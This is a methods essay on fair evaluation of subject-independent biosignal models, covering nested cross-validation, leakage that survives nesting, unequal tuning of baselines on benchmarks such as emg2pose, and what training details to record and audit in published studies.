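Step 5 averages scores across the inner groups before picking an epoch, because picking the best epoch separately for each group would make a combination with strongly fluctuating scores look better than it is. Even with averaging, a constant learning rate still has a small advantage, because it can use the best of 100 epochs while a cosine schedule has only one final score. This may lead to a slightly worse choice of settings, but it can't inflate the reported score, because steps 3 to 6 don't use the test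 person's data.

In their nested runs, Del Pup and colleagues skipped step 6 and tested every inner model on the test people. This saves a training run, but each model is trained on fewer people, and each test person gets several scores, which the researcher has to combine.

### What the score describes

Step 8 can average over windows or over people. Suppose the models get 90% of 900 windows right for one person and 50% of 100 windows right for another. The average is 86% over windows and 70% over people. Baygin and colleagues advise labelling the two clearly, since both can be informative. The average over people is the relevant one for a claim about the next new person.

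With 20 people, the procedure tests 20 models, which may have different training settings. The search might pick the long cosine schedule for 13 of them and other settings for the remaining seven. Like any leave-one-subject-out average, the score measures a training procedure rather than one set of weights, but here the procedure includes the search. Baygin and colleagues suggest checking how often the search picked each setting. If the picks vary widely, either the settings hardly matter or the validation scores are too noisy to rank them.

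The model for actual use comes from one more pass through steps 3 to 6, with all 20 people and no test person. This final model has no test score of its own, so the nested average is the best estimate of its accuracy. That estimate may be slightly low because each tested model was trained on 19 people instead of 20. Deploying whichever of the 20 tested models scored highest would be a mistake, because its test person was probably easy to classify.

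If new participants become available later, researchers can test the final model directly on them. But if the researchers change the model in response to the results, those participants' recordings become development data, and the changed model needs another test on new people.

### Folds and training runs

Full nesting leaves out one test person and one validation person at a time. If the stopping point is the only setting to choose, this requires n(n − 1) training runs for n people, which is 380 runs for 20 people, 2,450 for 50 and 9,900 for 100.

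Del Pup and colleagues recommend full nesting for up to 20 people. For 21 to 50 people, they suggest testing on one person at a time with ten inner groups, which takes at most 500 runs. For more than 50, they suggest ten test groups with ten inner groups each, which always takes 100 runs.

These counts are for one recipe and one seed. With O test groups, I inner groups, L combinations of settings and S seeds, the full procedure takes

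runs = S · O · (I · L + 1)

where the 1 stands for the final run in step 6. The table applies this formula to the three designs, except in the column for one recipe, which has no final run.

| Design | One recipe, one seed | 12 combinations, one seed | 12 combinations, five seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 people, full nesting | 380 | 4,580 | 22,900 |
| 50 people, one tested at a time, ten inner groups | 500 | 6,050 | 30,250 |
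| More than 50 people, ten by ten | 100 | 1,210 | 6,050 |

At five minutes per run on one graphics card, 380 runs take 32 hours and 22,900 take about 80 days. For a larger network at an hour per run, even the 1,210 runs in the last row take 50 days.

The number of combinations usually has the largest effect on how many training runs a search needs. In an example from Baygin and colleagues, five settings with four values each make 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. With ten test groups and five inner groups, the search takes 51,210 runs. Trying 100 random combinations instead takes 5,010. Keeping all 1,024 but using three inner groups takes 30,730. Trying fewer combinations also gives fewer chances to pick one that did well on the validation people by luck. Any method that narrows the search as it goes has to start again for each test group, or the test people's data will influence the search.

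Researchers can also search with one seed and use several only for the final runs. In the ten-by-ten design with 12 combinations, using five seeds only for the final runs takes 1,250 runs in total, compared with 6,050 if the search also uses five.

For medium-sized datasets, Del Pup and colleagues prefer inner groups to one validation person at a time, because a network can overfit to one person. They recommend full nesting for datasets of up to 20 people, but the same argument applies there. Averaging over all the validation people, as in step 5, largely solves this problem, and it works with inner groups too. With 20 people, using five inner groups of about four cuts the search over 12 combinations from 4,580 runs to 1,220. The inner models then learn from about 15 people instead of 18, so their best training length may be a slightly worse guide to the final model's.

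Testing on one person at a time has another drawback when each person has only one label, because the mix of labels in the training set then depends on the test person's label. *Fusion Techniques of Time Frequency-based Images to Predict the Outcome of rTMS* (Korani, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) used EEG to predict which of 15 patients with depression would respond to repetitive transcranial magnetic stimulation (rTMS), which applies magnetic pulses to the brain. Nine responded and six did not. Leaving out a responder leaves 8 responders among the 14 training patients (57%), while leaving out a non-responder leaves 9 (64%).

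A model that ignored the EEG and predicted the share of responders in its training set would therefore give every non-responder a higher score than any responder. Its AUC would be 0, even though it used no information about the individual patients. To prevent this, Korani and colleagues used three test groups, each with three responders and two non-responders, so that every training set had the same share of responders. However, each model was then trained on ten patients instead of 14.

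### Cheaper options

The sound option that needs the least computation is to fix the recipe in advance, using earlier data from other people. Testing it on 20 people takes 20 runs. Baygin and colleagues note that nesting adds little when researchers settled the whole procedure before they examined the data. As with a fixed training length, the recipe may be a poor fit for the new data or for one of the compared methods.

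A researcher can also search with one inner split instead of several, but the choice of settings is less reliable because it depends on who happens to be in the validation group. For each test person, the researcher sets aside one group of validation people, chooses the combination of settings by their scores and retrains. With 20 people and 12 combinations, this takes 260 runs. The researcher should decide in advance how to choose the validation group.

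Korani and colleagues used one inner split of the training patients' data to decide when to stop training, when to change the learning rate and where to set the threshold for predicting a response. With only ten training patients, a split by whole patients leaves data from very few people for making all three decisions.

Tuning on another dataset means a study doesn't need its own search, and several later studies can reuse the settings. The settings may not transfer well, as Shen and colleagues found for learning rates, and a training length in epochs has to be converted to updates if the datasets differ in size.

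Some large benchmarks provide separate validation and test users, so each combination of settings needs only one training run. One is emg2pose, which tests how well models estimate hand positions from muscle signals recorded at the wrist. *REACT* (Xie and Cheung, 2026) describes its split of 193 users into 158 for training, 15 for validation and 20 for testing on new people. Researchers can use data from the 15 validation users to choose both the combination and the stopping point.

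The test set contains recordings from 178 users. Of these, 20 were held out of training, and the other 158 are training users making movements that were not in the training data. Scores on the training users' recordings measure how well a model handles new movements, not new people, so a claim about new users should rest on the 20 held-out users alone.

A fixed split has only one group of test people, so the score depends on who they are. Xie and Cheung added a component that adapts a pretrained network to each user from a few short recordings. On 20 held-out users, it lowered the average error in joint angles from 12.2 to 12.0 degrees. They give no confidence interval for the difference. With 20 users, a gain of 0.2 degrees is distinguishable from zero only if the standard deviation of the gain across users is below about 0.4 degrees.

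A fixed split doesn't make the training equal either. Xie and Cheung added a new component to a pretrained network and trained the two together for two more epochs. Their baseline was the same pretrained network with no extra training. They argue that any improvement must come from the component because both models start from the same network, but the extra training could also have helped. Giving the baseline the same two epochs would show how much the component contributes.

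### Leaks that survive nesting

Nested cross-validation protects only the choices made inside it. A learning rate taken from an earlier paper on the same public dataset may have been tuned on people who are now test people. The same problem can arise with network architectures. Del Pup and colleagues chose their learning rates with data from people who were also test people, which is a mild case. The remedy is to choose the value again in the inner loop, from a range set without reference to this dataset, or to take it from a study of other people.

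Fitting preprocessing to everyone's data before the split can leak information about the test people. Choosing features by how well they match the labels is especially risky. Baygin and colleagues illustrate this with constructed results for 60 random labels and 10,000 noise features. Accuracy is 93.3% when all the labels are used to select features, but 51.7% when only training data is used.

Averages, scaling factors and principal components calculated over everyone also leak information from the test people, though usually less, because they don't use labels. A filter with preset limits is safe because its limits don't depend on the data. Scaling a recording by its own mean and spread is also fine if the finished device will have the whole recording before it makes a prediction.

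Even with nested cross-validation, researchers can still pick the best inner split after seeing the test scores. Del Pup and colleagues calculated the effect of doing this. In their full nesting, the best and worst scores for one test person were typically 20 to 30 points apart on the movement task, and on the disease tasks they sometimes covered almost the whole range from 0% to 100%. The procedure above leaves no such choice, because step 6 produces a single model for each test person and seed.

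Repeatedly checking the outer score is harder to prevent. A researcher may run the nested procedure, see a disappointing average, change the network and run it again. Each run is sound, but choosing between them by outer score is test-set tuning. With 20 people and the chance variation assumed earlier, the best of ten equally good versions would look about 1.5 points better than it is.

Researchers can protect the result by developing the method on another dataset and running the nested evaluation once at the end, or by keeping some people out of all development and testing the finished procedure on them once. If neither is possible, they should at least report how many versions they evaluated.

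Shuffling the labels can reveal some of these leaks. The researcher assigns the diagnoses to people at random and repeats the whole analysis, including preprocessing and the search for settings. If accuracy stays clearly above chance over many shuffles, information is leaking. The test can't detect an inherited learning rate or a decision the researcher made after looking at the outer scores, because the program doesn't repeat those choices for the shuffled labels.

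### Eight networks chosen on mixed segments

In the depression study, Korani and colleagues cut each patient's EEG into 20-second segments and turned them into images of how the strength of each frequency changed over time. They compared eight convolutional networks using a faulty split, which put segments from the same patients in both the training and test sets. Accuracy ranged from 94.59% to 99.90%, and they kept the network with the highest score for the rest of the study.

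They later ran all eight networks with both kinds of split, using the same code and training settings. The table gives the AUC for the 15 patients. For the last column, they combined each patient's segments into one prediction before calculating the AUC.

| Network | Weights (millions) | Patients mixed, per segment | Patients kept apart, per segment | Patients kept apart, per patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
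| 8 (chosen) | 0.41 | 0.997 | 0.470 | 0.478 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.995 | 0.443 | 0.437 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.995 | 0.474 | 0.437 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 0.992 | 0.464 | 0.459 |
| 7 | 206 | 0.982 | 0.470 | 0.493 |
| 6 | 206 | 0.971 | 0.455 | 0.431 |
| 4 | 206 | 0.951 | 0.481 | 0.472 |
| 5 | 0.39 | 0.861 | 0.456 | 0.461 |

All eight networks had a perfect per-patient AUC of 1.000 when patients were mixed between the training and test data, but fell to between 0.431 and 0.493, no better than guessing, when patients were kept apart. The networks' order with patients mixed did not predict their order on new patients (the rank correlation between the first and last AUC columns is −0.04). The mixed comparison had probably favoured networks that were good at recognising individual patients.

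With so few patients, there could still be small real differences between the networks that the results don't show. For the chosen network, the 95% interval for AUC ran from 0.14 to 0.82. In a second group of 46 patients, the same network again scored close to 0.5 on each of four kinds of image, with intervals from about 0.30 to 0.67.

The chosen network did much better when Korani and colleagues placed two kinds of frequency image side by side, reaching an AUC of 0.874 for the 15 patients with patients kept apart. The network seems to have been chosen using these joined images, since the 99.90% matches the accuracy reported for them, but the later comparison of all eight networks used single images. Nobody has tested the other seven on the joined images with patients kept apart, so the finding that the choice did not help predict performance on new patients applies only to the single images.

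The high score is doubtful. In the group of 46 patients, similar joined images, with the two halves in the opposite order, gave an AUC of only 0.514. In the 15 patients, each kind of image performed at chance by itself, and so did the two overlaid. An unnoticed difference in how the joined images were prepared for responders and non-responders could produce this pattern, and the study does not rule this out.

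Korani and colleagues tested the result by shuffling the patients' outcomes 200 times. No shuffled run matched the real score, which gives p = 0.005, just below their threshold of 0.00625 for eight comparisons. But the study tried at least 14 ways of preparing or combining the images on these patients, and correcting for 14 would lower the threshold to 0.0036. The lowest p-value that 200 shuffles can give is about 0.005, so it would take more shuffles to tell whether the result passes.

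## Comparing a new method with published results whose training is not fully known

Nested cross-validation can give a fair score for one method, but most papers also have to show that their method beats an earlier one, whose training may be only partly known. There are three ways to get a score for the earlier method, and each supports a different claim.

Copying the older method's published score avoids the work of retraining it and the risk of training it badly. A published average doesn't allow a person-by-person comparison, and comparing averages is fair only if both papers test on the same people and score the results in the same way. Even then, a better score shows only that one combination of network and training recipe beat another.

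Running a published model from its released weights removes differences in scoring, because the researcher can test it and the new model on identical windows. But the published model keeps its original training, which may have been too short or poorly tuned.

A claim that a new network or component is better in itself depends on retraining the older method, because only retraining can make the training equal. However, researchers can easily train the older method badly without meaning to. The networks that Liu and colleagues rebuilt for LibEER, for example, fell short of the published results on average. If a retrained baseline scores well below its published result, the paper should report both scores.

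### A revised recipe for the emg2pose baselines

Recent work on emg2pose, the wrist-muscle benchmark described in the previous section, includes all three kinds of comparison. Models predict 20 joint angles of the hand, and the error is the average difference in degrees from the true angles. In the Tracking task, the model receives the true hand pose at the start of each five-second window, while in the Regression task it receives only the muscle signals. Unless stated otherwise, the errors below are for the 20 held-out users making kinds of movement that also occur in the training data.

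*emg2pose* (Salter, Warren and colleagues, 2024) introduced the benchmark and baseline models. One model predicts joint angles directly (position decoding). Another, vemg2pose, predicts small changes in the angles and adds them up (velocity decoding). Velocity decoding did better, and vemg2pose became the usual baseline.

In *Re-evaluating Position and Velocity Decoding for Hand Pose Estimation with Surface Electromyography*, Hadidi, Lee and colleagues (2026) kept the core architecture and revised the training. They replaced a constant learning rate with 10 epochs of warm-up and 140 epochs of cosine decay, and switched to an optimiser with weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero. They also tried three values for the constant that multiplies the decoder's output, which the original study left at 0.01. The table gives the errors in degrees.

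| Task and training | Position, original | Position, revised | Velocity, original | Velocity, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking | 11.33 | 7.35 | 7.70 | 7.64 |
| Regression | 12.57 | 12.19 | 12.24 | 12.17 |
| Regression, trained on both tasks | – | 11.54 | – | 11.64 |

In Tracking, velocity decoding had led by 3.63 degrees. After the revision, position decoding led by 0.29.

The original position model's Tracking error of 11.33 degrees was a warning sign, because it was worse than the 10.48 degrees that Hadidi and colleagues obtained by assuming that the hand never moves. When they trained a position model with the multiplier at 0.01, many of the nine runs got stuck predicting almost no movement, but training was stable at 0.1.

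The fall from 11.33 to 7.35 degrees reflects changes to both the decoder and the training. The original position model had a simpler decoder without memory, while the revised one had the same type of decoder as vemg2pose. The optimiser, schedule and multiplier also changed. The study does not separate these contributions.

The velocity models give a better idea of the recipe's effect because both versions had the same type of decoder. Their error fell by only 0.06 degrees in Tracking and 0.07 in Regression, and even these changes had several causes, including a learned starting pose in Regression. Training on both tasks together had a larger effect, lowering the Regression error by 0.65 degrees for position decoding and 0.53 for velocity decoding.

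### Four new methods on the same benchmark

Four papers published between May and November 2026 compared new methods with these baselines. Xie and Cheung extended vemg2pose with their component for adapting to each user. *Neuromotor Hierarchy Network* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller network loosely modelled on how nerves control muscles. *EMG-GPT* (Magni, Potamias and colleagues, 2026) and *InterBand-EMG* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describe networks that were pretrained on muscle signals without pose labels and then fine-tuned.

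The last two columns give the new method's error first and the older method's second, in degrees.

| Paper | Main older method and its training | Training of the new method | Averaging | Regression | Tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and Cheung | vemg2pose, released weights; constant learning rate | Released weights plus a new component, four more epochs | Not stated | 12.0 / 12.2 | 7.4 / 7.7 |
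| Magni and colleagues | vemg2pose, published scores; constant learning rate | Pretraining, then fine-tuning | Equal weight for each user | 12.80 / 12.2 | 8.89 / 7.7 |
| The same | vemg2pose, released weights on the new method's test windows | The same | Equal weight for each user | 12.80 / 12.80 | 8.89 / 8.57 |
| Wang and colleagues | Best revised position models, published scores; cosine schedule | From scratch, cosine schedule, five seeds | Over seeds for each user, then over users | 11.38 / 11.54 | 7.30 / 7.35 |
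| Guo and colleagues | Network of Wang and colleagues, published score; cosine schedule | Pretraining, then 50 epochs of fine-tuning | Two conflicting descriptions | – | 7.28 / 7.30 |

Ranking the new methods by these errors would be a mistake, because the papers used different scoring as well as different training.

### What copied scores can hide

To measure how much the scoring matters, Magni and colleagues ran the released vemg2pose weights, without retraining, on the windows they had used for their own model. The error for held-out users rose from the published 7.7 degrees to 8.57 in Tracking, and from 12.2 to 12.80 in Regression. The weights and the people were the same, so the difference must come from how the two papers chose and scored the windows.

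The new model was behind the published scores by 0.6 degrees in Regression and 1.2 in Tracking. When the weights behind those scores were tested on the same windows as the new model, it was level in Regression and behind by 0.32 degrees in Tracking. The correction also varied between tests. When both the people and the movements were new, the Regression error of vemg2pose fell slightly, from 15.8 to 15.73 degrees. Adding a constant would therefore not convert one paper's scores to another's.

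Wang and colleagues copied published scores for their main comparison, in which their model led by 0.16 degrees in Regression and 0.05 in Tracking. They followed the benchmark's own protocol, so their scoring probably differs much less from the original. But with 20 users, a lead of 0.05 degrees is distinguishable from zero only if the difference between the two models has a standard deviation across users below about 0.11 degrees. Checking this requires each user's score from both models, but the copied scores are averages.

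Researchers who copy published scores also have to choose which one to compare against. For Regression, Wang and colleagues took the velocity model trained on both tasks as the strongest baseline, and their method improves on it by 2.2% on held-out users. The position model trained on both tasks did better on those users, and the improvement over it is 1.4%. Their network has about half as many weights as either baseline, an advantage that does not depend on the scoring.

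Guo and colleagues report an even smaller lead over that network, of 0.02 degrees. Elsewhere in the paper, they give their model's error as 7.33 degrees instead of 7.28, which would put it behind. In the caption of their results table, they describe an average over frames with a spread across three seeds, but in an appendix they describe an average over users. The appendix is probably right, because the spread of 0.92 degrees is implausibly large for three seeds and close to the spread between users in other papers.

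Researchers can test whether copied scores are comparable by running an older method's released weights through the new scoring code. If this reproduces the published score, the copied scores of other methods tested under the same protocol are probably comparable too.

### Released weights and the missing control

Xie and Cheung used the released vemg2pose network as their baseline and gave only their own model further training. They first trained the new component for two epochs with the original network frozen, then trained both together for another two. The baseline's twelve scores in their results table are identical to the published ones, as they should be if the new scoring code matches the original.

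The missing control is the released network trained further with the same data, optimiser, learning rates and number of epochs, but without the new component. Any improvement of the full method over this control would come from the component, and the rest of its improvement over the released network would come from the extra training.

Further training alone could well have helped. The released weights came from training at a constant learning rate, so the network had not taken the small late steps that average out noise. The added epochs used a base rate of 0.0001, with lower rates in the original network's layers nearest the input.

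The revised velocity models suggest how much a better training recipe can improve results without a new component. They used no calibration recordings from the test users, while Xie and Cheung's model used 15 from each. The table compares the errors in degrees.

| Test | Task | Released vemg2pose | With the new component | Velocity decoding, revised recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New users | Regression | 12.2 | 12.0 | 12.17 |
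| New users | Tracking | 7.7 | 7.4 | 7.64 |
| New movements | Regression | 15.2 | 14.6 | 14.62 |
| New movements | Tracking | 11.2 | 10.9 | 10.76 |
| Both new | Regression | 15.8 | 15.3 | 15.35 |
| Both new | Tracking | 11.0 | 10.8 | 10.75 |

In the four tests with new movements, the revised recipe did about as well as the new component or slightly better. The component did better only for new users making familiar movements, by 0.17 and 0.24 degrees. That might be a real benefit of calibration, but this comparison isn't enough to tell, because the revised models started from random weights and trained for 150 epochs.

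The control would take at most about four hours on one graphics card, the time Xie and Cheung needed for the whole procedure. Two further tests would add little work. Testing after the first two epochs would show what the component achieves while the original network is unchanged. Testing the finished model without calibration recordings, which its design allows, would show how much of the improvement depends on information about the user.

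### Retrained baselines can still be at a disadvantage

Guo and colleagues also introduced their own dataset, SynapMyo, and retrained the older methods on it. Their model had a Tracking error of 5.06 degrees on its held-out users, compared with 6.04 for vemg2pose, and both models had the same test windows. This lead of nearly one degree is far larger than the 0.02-degree lead on emg2pose.

The training may not have been equal. The paper trained vemg2pose for 20 epochs at a constant learning rate, the kind of schedule that the revised recipe had already replaced, and gives only a placeholder for its own model's settings on SynapMyo. The retrained position model is a clearer cause for concern. Its error was 14.03 degrees, worse than the 10.93 degrees from assuming a motionless hand. The original position model also did worse than a motionless hand on emg2pose. The revised version no longer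 did, but its decoder had changed as well as its training.

In an experiment closer to a proper control, they fine-tuned the same network with and without pretraining on emg2pose, using the same downstream recipe and seed. Pretraining lowered the error on held-out users by 3.6%, or roughly 0.3 degrees. This result is better evidence about the method than the 0.02-degree lead over another paper's network.

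Even so, the shared recipe may favour the pretrained network. It multiplies the learning rate by 0.65 for each layer further from the output, which protects what the early layers have already learned. In an encoder with twelve blocks, the first block trains at less than 1% of the full rate. The network without pretraining starts with nothing learned to protect, so it may have trained too slowly. Jeon and colleagues avoided this problem by giving networks with random starting weights a learning rate ten times higher.

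The rule for choosing a checkpoint can also differ between the new method and the published result. In *SplashNet*, Hadidi, Chan and colleagues (2025) developed a network that recognises typing from muscle signals at both wrists. They used four people outside the training set for validation, whereas the earlier baseline had used later sessions from its training people. Without a language model, that baseline misrecognised 22.5% of characters typed by its training people but 55.4% of those typed by eight unseen people.

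With a language model correcting the output, the first change in their step-by-step comparison lowered the error on the eight unseen people from 51.8% to 47.2%. They label this step as a change to coarser frequency bands. But they copied the 51.8% from the earlier study, so the step probably also includes the new choice of validation people. Retraining the original network and choosing its checkpoint with the same four people would separate the two effects. The later steps, which brought the error down to 35.7%, do not have this problem.

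### Untuned baselines in recommender systems

Research on recommender systems has long compared new methods with weak baselines. A new user in this field is also someone whose data the system did not learn from, although many tests instead hide some choices of users already in the training data. *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (2019) re-ran neural methods from leading conferences. It reproduced 12 of them, and 11 of those performed worse than properly tuned simpler methods, such as recommending what similar users liked. Many of the original papers had tuned the new method carefully and the older ones little or not at all. Later papers then used the neural methods as their baselines, which spread the weak results.

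*Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) shows how tuning the baseline can reverse a result. It studies phones that adapt a language model to their owner by training a small add-on, called an adapter. When the manufacturer replaces the underlying model, the old adapter no longer fits. The paper's method trains a new adapter to imitate the old personalised model, without the user's original labels. The obvious baseline is to retrain on those labels.

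One task was to write headlines in the style of each of ten users. The score measures overlap with the user's real headline, so higher is better. Before the upgrade, the smaller of two models scored 12.66 and the larger 13.41. The table gives the scores after retraining, with the smaller model first.

| Learning rate | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 4 epochs | 8 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | 12.89 / 14.36 | 12.94 / 14.01 | – | – |
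| 0.0001 | 13.11 / 14.62 | 12.45 / 13.85 | 11.01 / 12.43 | 11.21 / 12.71 |
| 0.0002 | – | 12.15 / 13.37 | 10.74 / 12.07 | 10.87 / 12.35 |
| 0.0005 | – | 10.44 / 11.49 | 9.59 / 9.65 | 9.39 / 8.88 |

The original adapters had been trained for two epochs at a learning rate of 0.0002. Retraining with the same settings gave scores of 12.15 and 13.37, slightly below those from before the upgrade. Training for one epoch at 0.0001 gave 13.11 and 14.62. The learning rate mattered independently of training length, since lowering it from 0.0002 to 0.00005 at two epochs raised the scores by 0.79 and 0.64.

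The new method scored 12.31 and 13.63. It would have appeared to beat retraining with the original recipe by 0.16 and 0.26 points, but it lost to the tuned baseline by 0.80 and 0.99. Chen and colleagues reported the comparison with the tuned baseline, although they had tried 12 combinations of learning rate and length for retraining and only five lengths, at one learning rate, for their own method.

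They chose the retraining recipe for each user by its average score on the other nine users, so the user's own test articles did not affect the choice. Choosing it on each user's own test data would have added only 0.24 and 0.14 points on the headline task. On another task, predicting which tag a user would give a film, it would have added 3.0 and 1.6 percentage points. Repeated runs also varied more on the film task, by 2.35 and 2.99 points on average compared with 0.20 and 0.26 for headlines, so picking the best score would have benefited more from chance.

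For the film task, Chen and colleagues also ran the kind of control that was missing for the hand-pose component, repeating their procedure with a teacher model that had no information about the user. For the smallest upgrade, accuracy was 38.9% without personal training, 43.7% with this control and 56.2% with the personal teacher. Extra training on the user's films therefore explains 4.8 of the 17.3 points gained. In the other two upgrades, the control did no better than the model without personal training, so the whole gain depended on the personal teacher.

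### A rule for equal treatment

A comparison is fair when each method has the same opportunity to do well and the paper reports what that opportunity was. This has five parts:

1. Search the same range for settings that have the same role in both methods. Where one range would suit only one of them, as with the learning rates of pretrained and untrained networks, give each a range of similar width around values known to work for it. If the best value lies at the edge of a range, extend the range.
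2. Try the same number of combinations for each method, counting those tried during development. With 50 tries against one on 20 test people, the earlier calculation gave a false lead of about 2 points from luck alone.
3. Use the same stopping rule, monitored metric and validation people.
4. Match the training budget, and give any baseline that starts from the same weights the same further training. The budget alone can decide the winner, as it did between Odeyemi and Zhang's encoder and a linear classifier.
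5. Report the ranges, the number of combinations, the chosen values and the budget for every method, along with the baseline's published score and its retrained score.

A method with six sensitive settings is harder to tune in 20 tries than a method with two, so giving both the same number of tries does not guarantee equal tuning. Researchers can show how much this matters by plotting each method's best validation score against the number of combinations tried. If one curve is still rising when the search ends, that method may need more tries, and the paper should not yet conclude that it is worse.

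## Recording training choices and checking those of others

Readers can check whether a comparison was fair only if the researchers recorded how they trained each model. Otherwise, readers depend on the researchers' help. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020), a report on the NeurIPS 2019 machine-learning conference, cites Raff's earlier attempt to reproduce results from 255 papers. Raff succeeded with 63.5% of the results overall, 85% when the papers' authors helped and 4% when they did not reply. Pineau and colleagues caution that authors who knew their results would hold up may have been more willing to help, in which case the gap overstates the effect of their help.

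### What missing details cost

In *Improving the Reproducibility of Deep Learning Software*, Ravi, Goel and colleagues (2025) tried to retrain TRUNK, an image classifier made of many small networks arranged in a tree. The released weights scored 91.99% on the CIFAR-10 photographs, but the training settings for that dataset were missing. With settings borrowed from another dataset, the retrained network scored 67.61%. Although one of TRUNK's creators was on the team, the best of six training recipes reached only 81.53%, about ten points below the released weights.

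The recipes also differed in how they altered the training images and built the tree, so we can't attribute the whole 14-point gain to the learning rate and batch size.

In another case, the only missing details were the batch size and learning rate. *ReproBridge* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to reproduce results from 36 papers. The released code for one model, HELIX, had a batch size of 32 and a learning rate of 0.00063. An older version, whose architecture matched the paper, had a batch size of 8 and a learning rate of 0.00058. With the older values, error was 15% lower on one task and 19% lower on another.

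Across all 36 papers, the agents reproduced 76.4% of results using the authors' code and 92.6% using a package with repaired code, installation steps, launch scripts and a written guide. Other agents reviewed the results that were reproduced only with the package, and attributed about a quarter of them to clearer settings and reporting rules.

### A minimum record

The record below describes an invented study. Ten people, P1 to P10, each completed 200 trials, imagining a left hand movement in 100 and a right hand movement in the other 100. The researchers tested on each person in turn, using three seeds per person, for a total of 30 runs.

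| Item | Entry | Ambiguity it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored people | The three people after the test person in numerical order, returning to P1 after P10; the other six train | Whether the test person influenced the stopping point |
| Monitored metric | Mean loss over the three people after each epoch; the earliest epoch wins a tie | Whether loss or accuracy picked the checkpoint |
| Patience and cap | 15 epochs (450 updates); 100 epochs | How long a run could continue without improving, and in total |
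| Checkpoint tested | Best, with no retraining | Whether the score belongs to the best, last or a retrained model |
| Selected epochs | Listed below for every run | Whether the cap or noise determined the choice |
| Schedule | Cosine from 0.001 to zero, planned for 100 epochs, no warm-up | What the learning rate was at the selected epoch |
| Updates | 30 per epoch; 660 to 1,350 before the selected checkpoint, leaving out failed runs | How much training an "epoch" represents |
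| Settings tried | Four peak learning rates, compared on 12 people from an earlier dataset | How many chances the method had, and whether test people helped to choose |
| Full evaluations | One | Whether the researchers changed the method after seeing test scores |
| Seeds | 1, 2 and 3, fixed in advance; all count | Whether the score is the best of several |
| Failed runs | Two of 30 predicted one class for every trial; both count | Whether the mean hides or omits collapsed runs |
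| Scores | Listed below; mean 68.0%, or 69.7% without the failed runs | How much people differ, and which people a rival method should be compared on |

Asterisks mark the failed runs.

| Person | Selected epochs, seeds 1 / 2 / 3 | Accuracy, seeds 1 / 2 / 3 (%) | Mean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 31 / 27 / 35 | 71 / 69 / 73 | 71 |
| P2 | 24 / 30 / 26 | 62 / 64 / 60 | 62 |
| P3 | 38 / 33 / 40 | 80 / 82 / 81 | 81 |
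| P4 | 27 / 1* / 30 | 66 / 50* / 67 | 61 |
| P5 | 45 / 39 / 42 | 77 / 75 / 76 | 76 |
| P6 | 22 / 26 / 25 | 55 / 57 / 56 | 56 |
| P7 | 35 / 32 / 29 | 70 / 72 / 68 | 70 |
| P8 | 29 / 34 / 31 | 64 / 63 / 65 | 64 |
| P9 | 41 / 37 / 2* | 84 / 85 / 50* | 73 |
| P10 | 28 / 31 / 33 | 66 / 65 / 67 | 66 |

The standard deviation between people, calculated from the last column, is 7.6 points, so a 95% interval extends about 5.4 points either side of 68.0%. The two failed runs lower the mean by 1.7 points.

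The record also shows a weakness in the invented study. Except in the failed runs, the selected checkpoints come from epochs 22 to 45 of a 100-epoch cosine schedule, when the learning rate was still 89% to 58% of its peak.

A configuration file is more exact than a description, but it still needs careful reading. The sample file that Ravi and colleagues publish for TRUNK specifies 20 epochs and a cosine schedule with a length of 10. In PyTorch, the library they used, this schedule lowers the learning rate to zero over 10 steps and then raises it again. If the program takes one step per epoch, the final epoch uses 98% of the peak rate. Most readers of "cosine schedule, 20 epochs" would assume that the rate ended near zero.

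Results for each seed matter because seeds can change a score a lot. In *Leakage-Audited Benchmarking Reveals Limited Evidence for Cross-Subject Auditory-Evoked EEG Vowel Perception Decoding* (2026), EEGNet's mean accuracy ranged from 18.3% to 23.6% across five seeds. Fixing the seed doesn't make a run fully repeatable. When Ravi and colleagues repeated their best TRUNK recipe with the same seed, accuracy fell from 81.53% to 79.72%. *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning* (Gundersen, Coakley and colleagues, 2023) cites a case in which 16 identical training runs ended with accuracies between 9% and 99%.

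The number of settings tried is the hardest entry to reconstruct later. Gundersen and colleagues cite a survey of two leading conferences, which found that researchers had tuned about 45% of hyperparameters by hand, and manual attempts are lost unless someone writes them down. *Large Reported CHB-MIT Adaptation Gains Disappear with Pretrained Encoders and Matched Probes*, a re-examination of seizure detection, comes with a decision log as well as result records and code.

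Releasing the prediction for every trial lets others make further checks. In the vowel study, two of the 14 listed models, EEGNet and EEGNet-FBCSP, had identical predictions, which showed that they were the same implementation.

### Auditing a published result

An audit of someone else's result starts with the code, if it is still available. *Do Papers Tell the Whole Story?* (2026) examined bioinformatics papers and found dead code links in five of 49. With working code, the audit has five steps:

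1. Find the stopping callback, the function that runs after each epoch and decides whether to stop. Trace its data back to the line that divides the people. If the data come from the test person, the reported score involves test-set tuning. If they come from the training people, test labels did not inflate the score, but the stopping point may be poor for new people. If they come from other people, this part of the evaluation is sound.
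2. Compare the settings in the code with those in the paper. If they differ, look for the command or configuration file that produced the published result. If there is none, nobody can tell which settings the score belongs to.
3. Search for a maximum taken over epochs, such as a "best accuracy" variable that the program updates after each test. If the program reports that value, the published score is probably the best test score of the run. If it only plots the test scores, no harm follows.
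4. Check whether the paper or its logs give the selected epochs. If the logs also contain test scores for every epoch, compare them with the published result. Validation on other people would rarely pick the best test epoch for everyone, so a perfect match in every fold strongly suggests that the test people decided. Missing epochs prove nothing, but they make the last step more important.
5. Rerun the training, then test the last checkpoint and the checkpoint that other people's data would have selected.

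In the first step, the auditor should look at the data as well as the variable names. Wang and colleagues found a data loader that assigned all 10,000 validation images to one class instead of 200. Correcting the labels lowered one network's validation loss from 8.90 to 2.29. A stopping rule that used the mislabelled images would have picked an almost arbitrary epoch.

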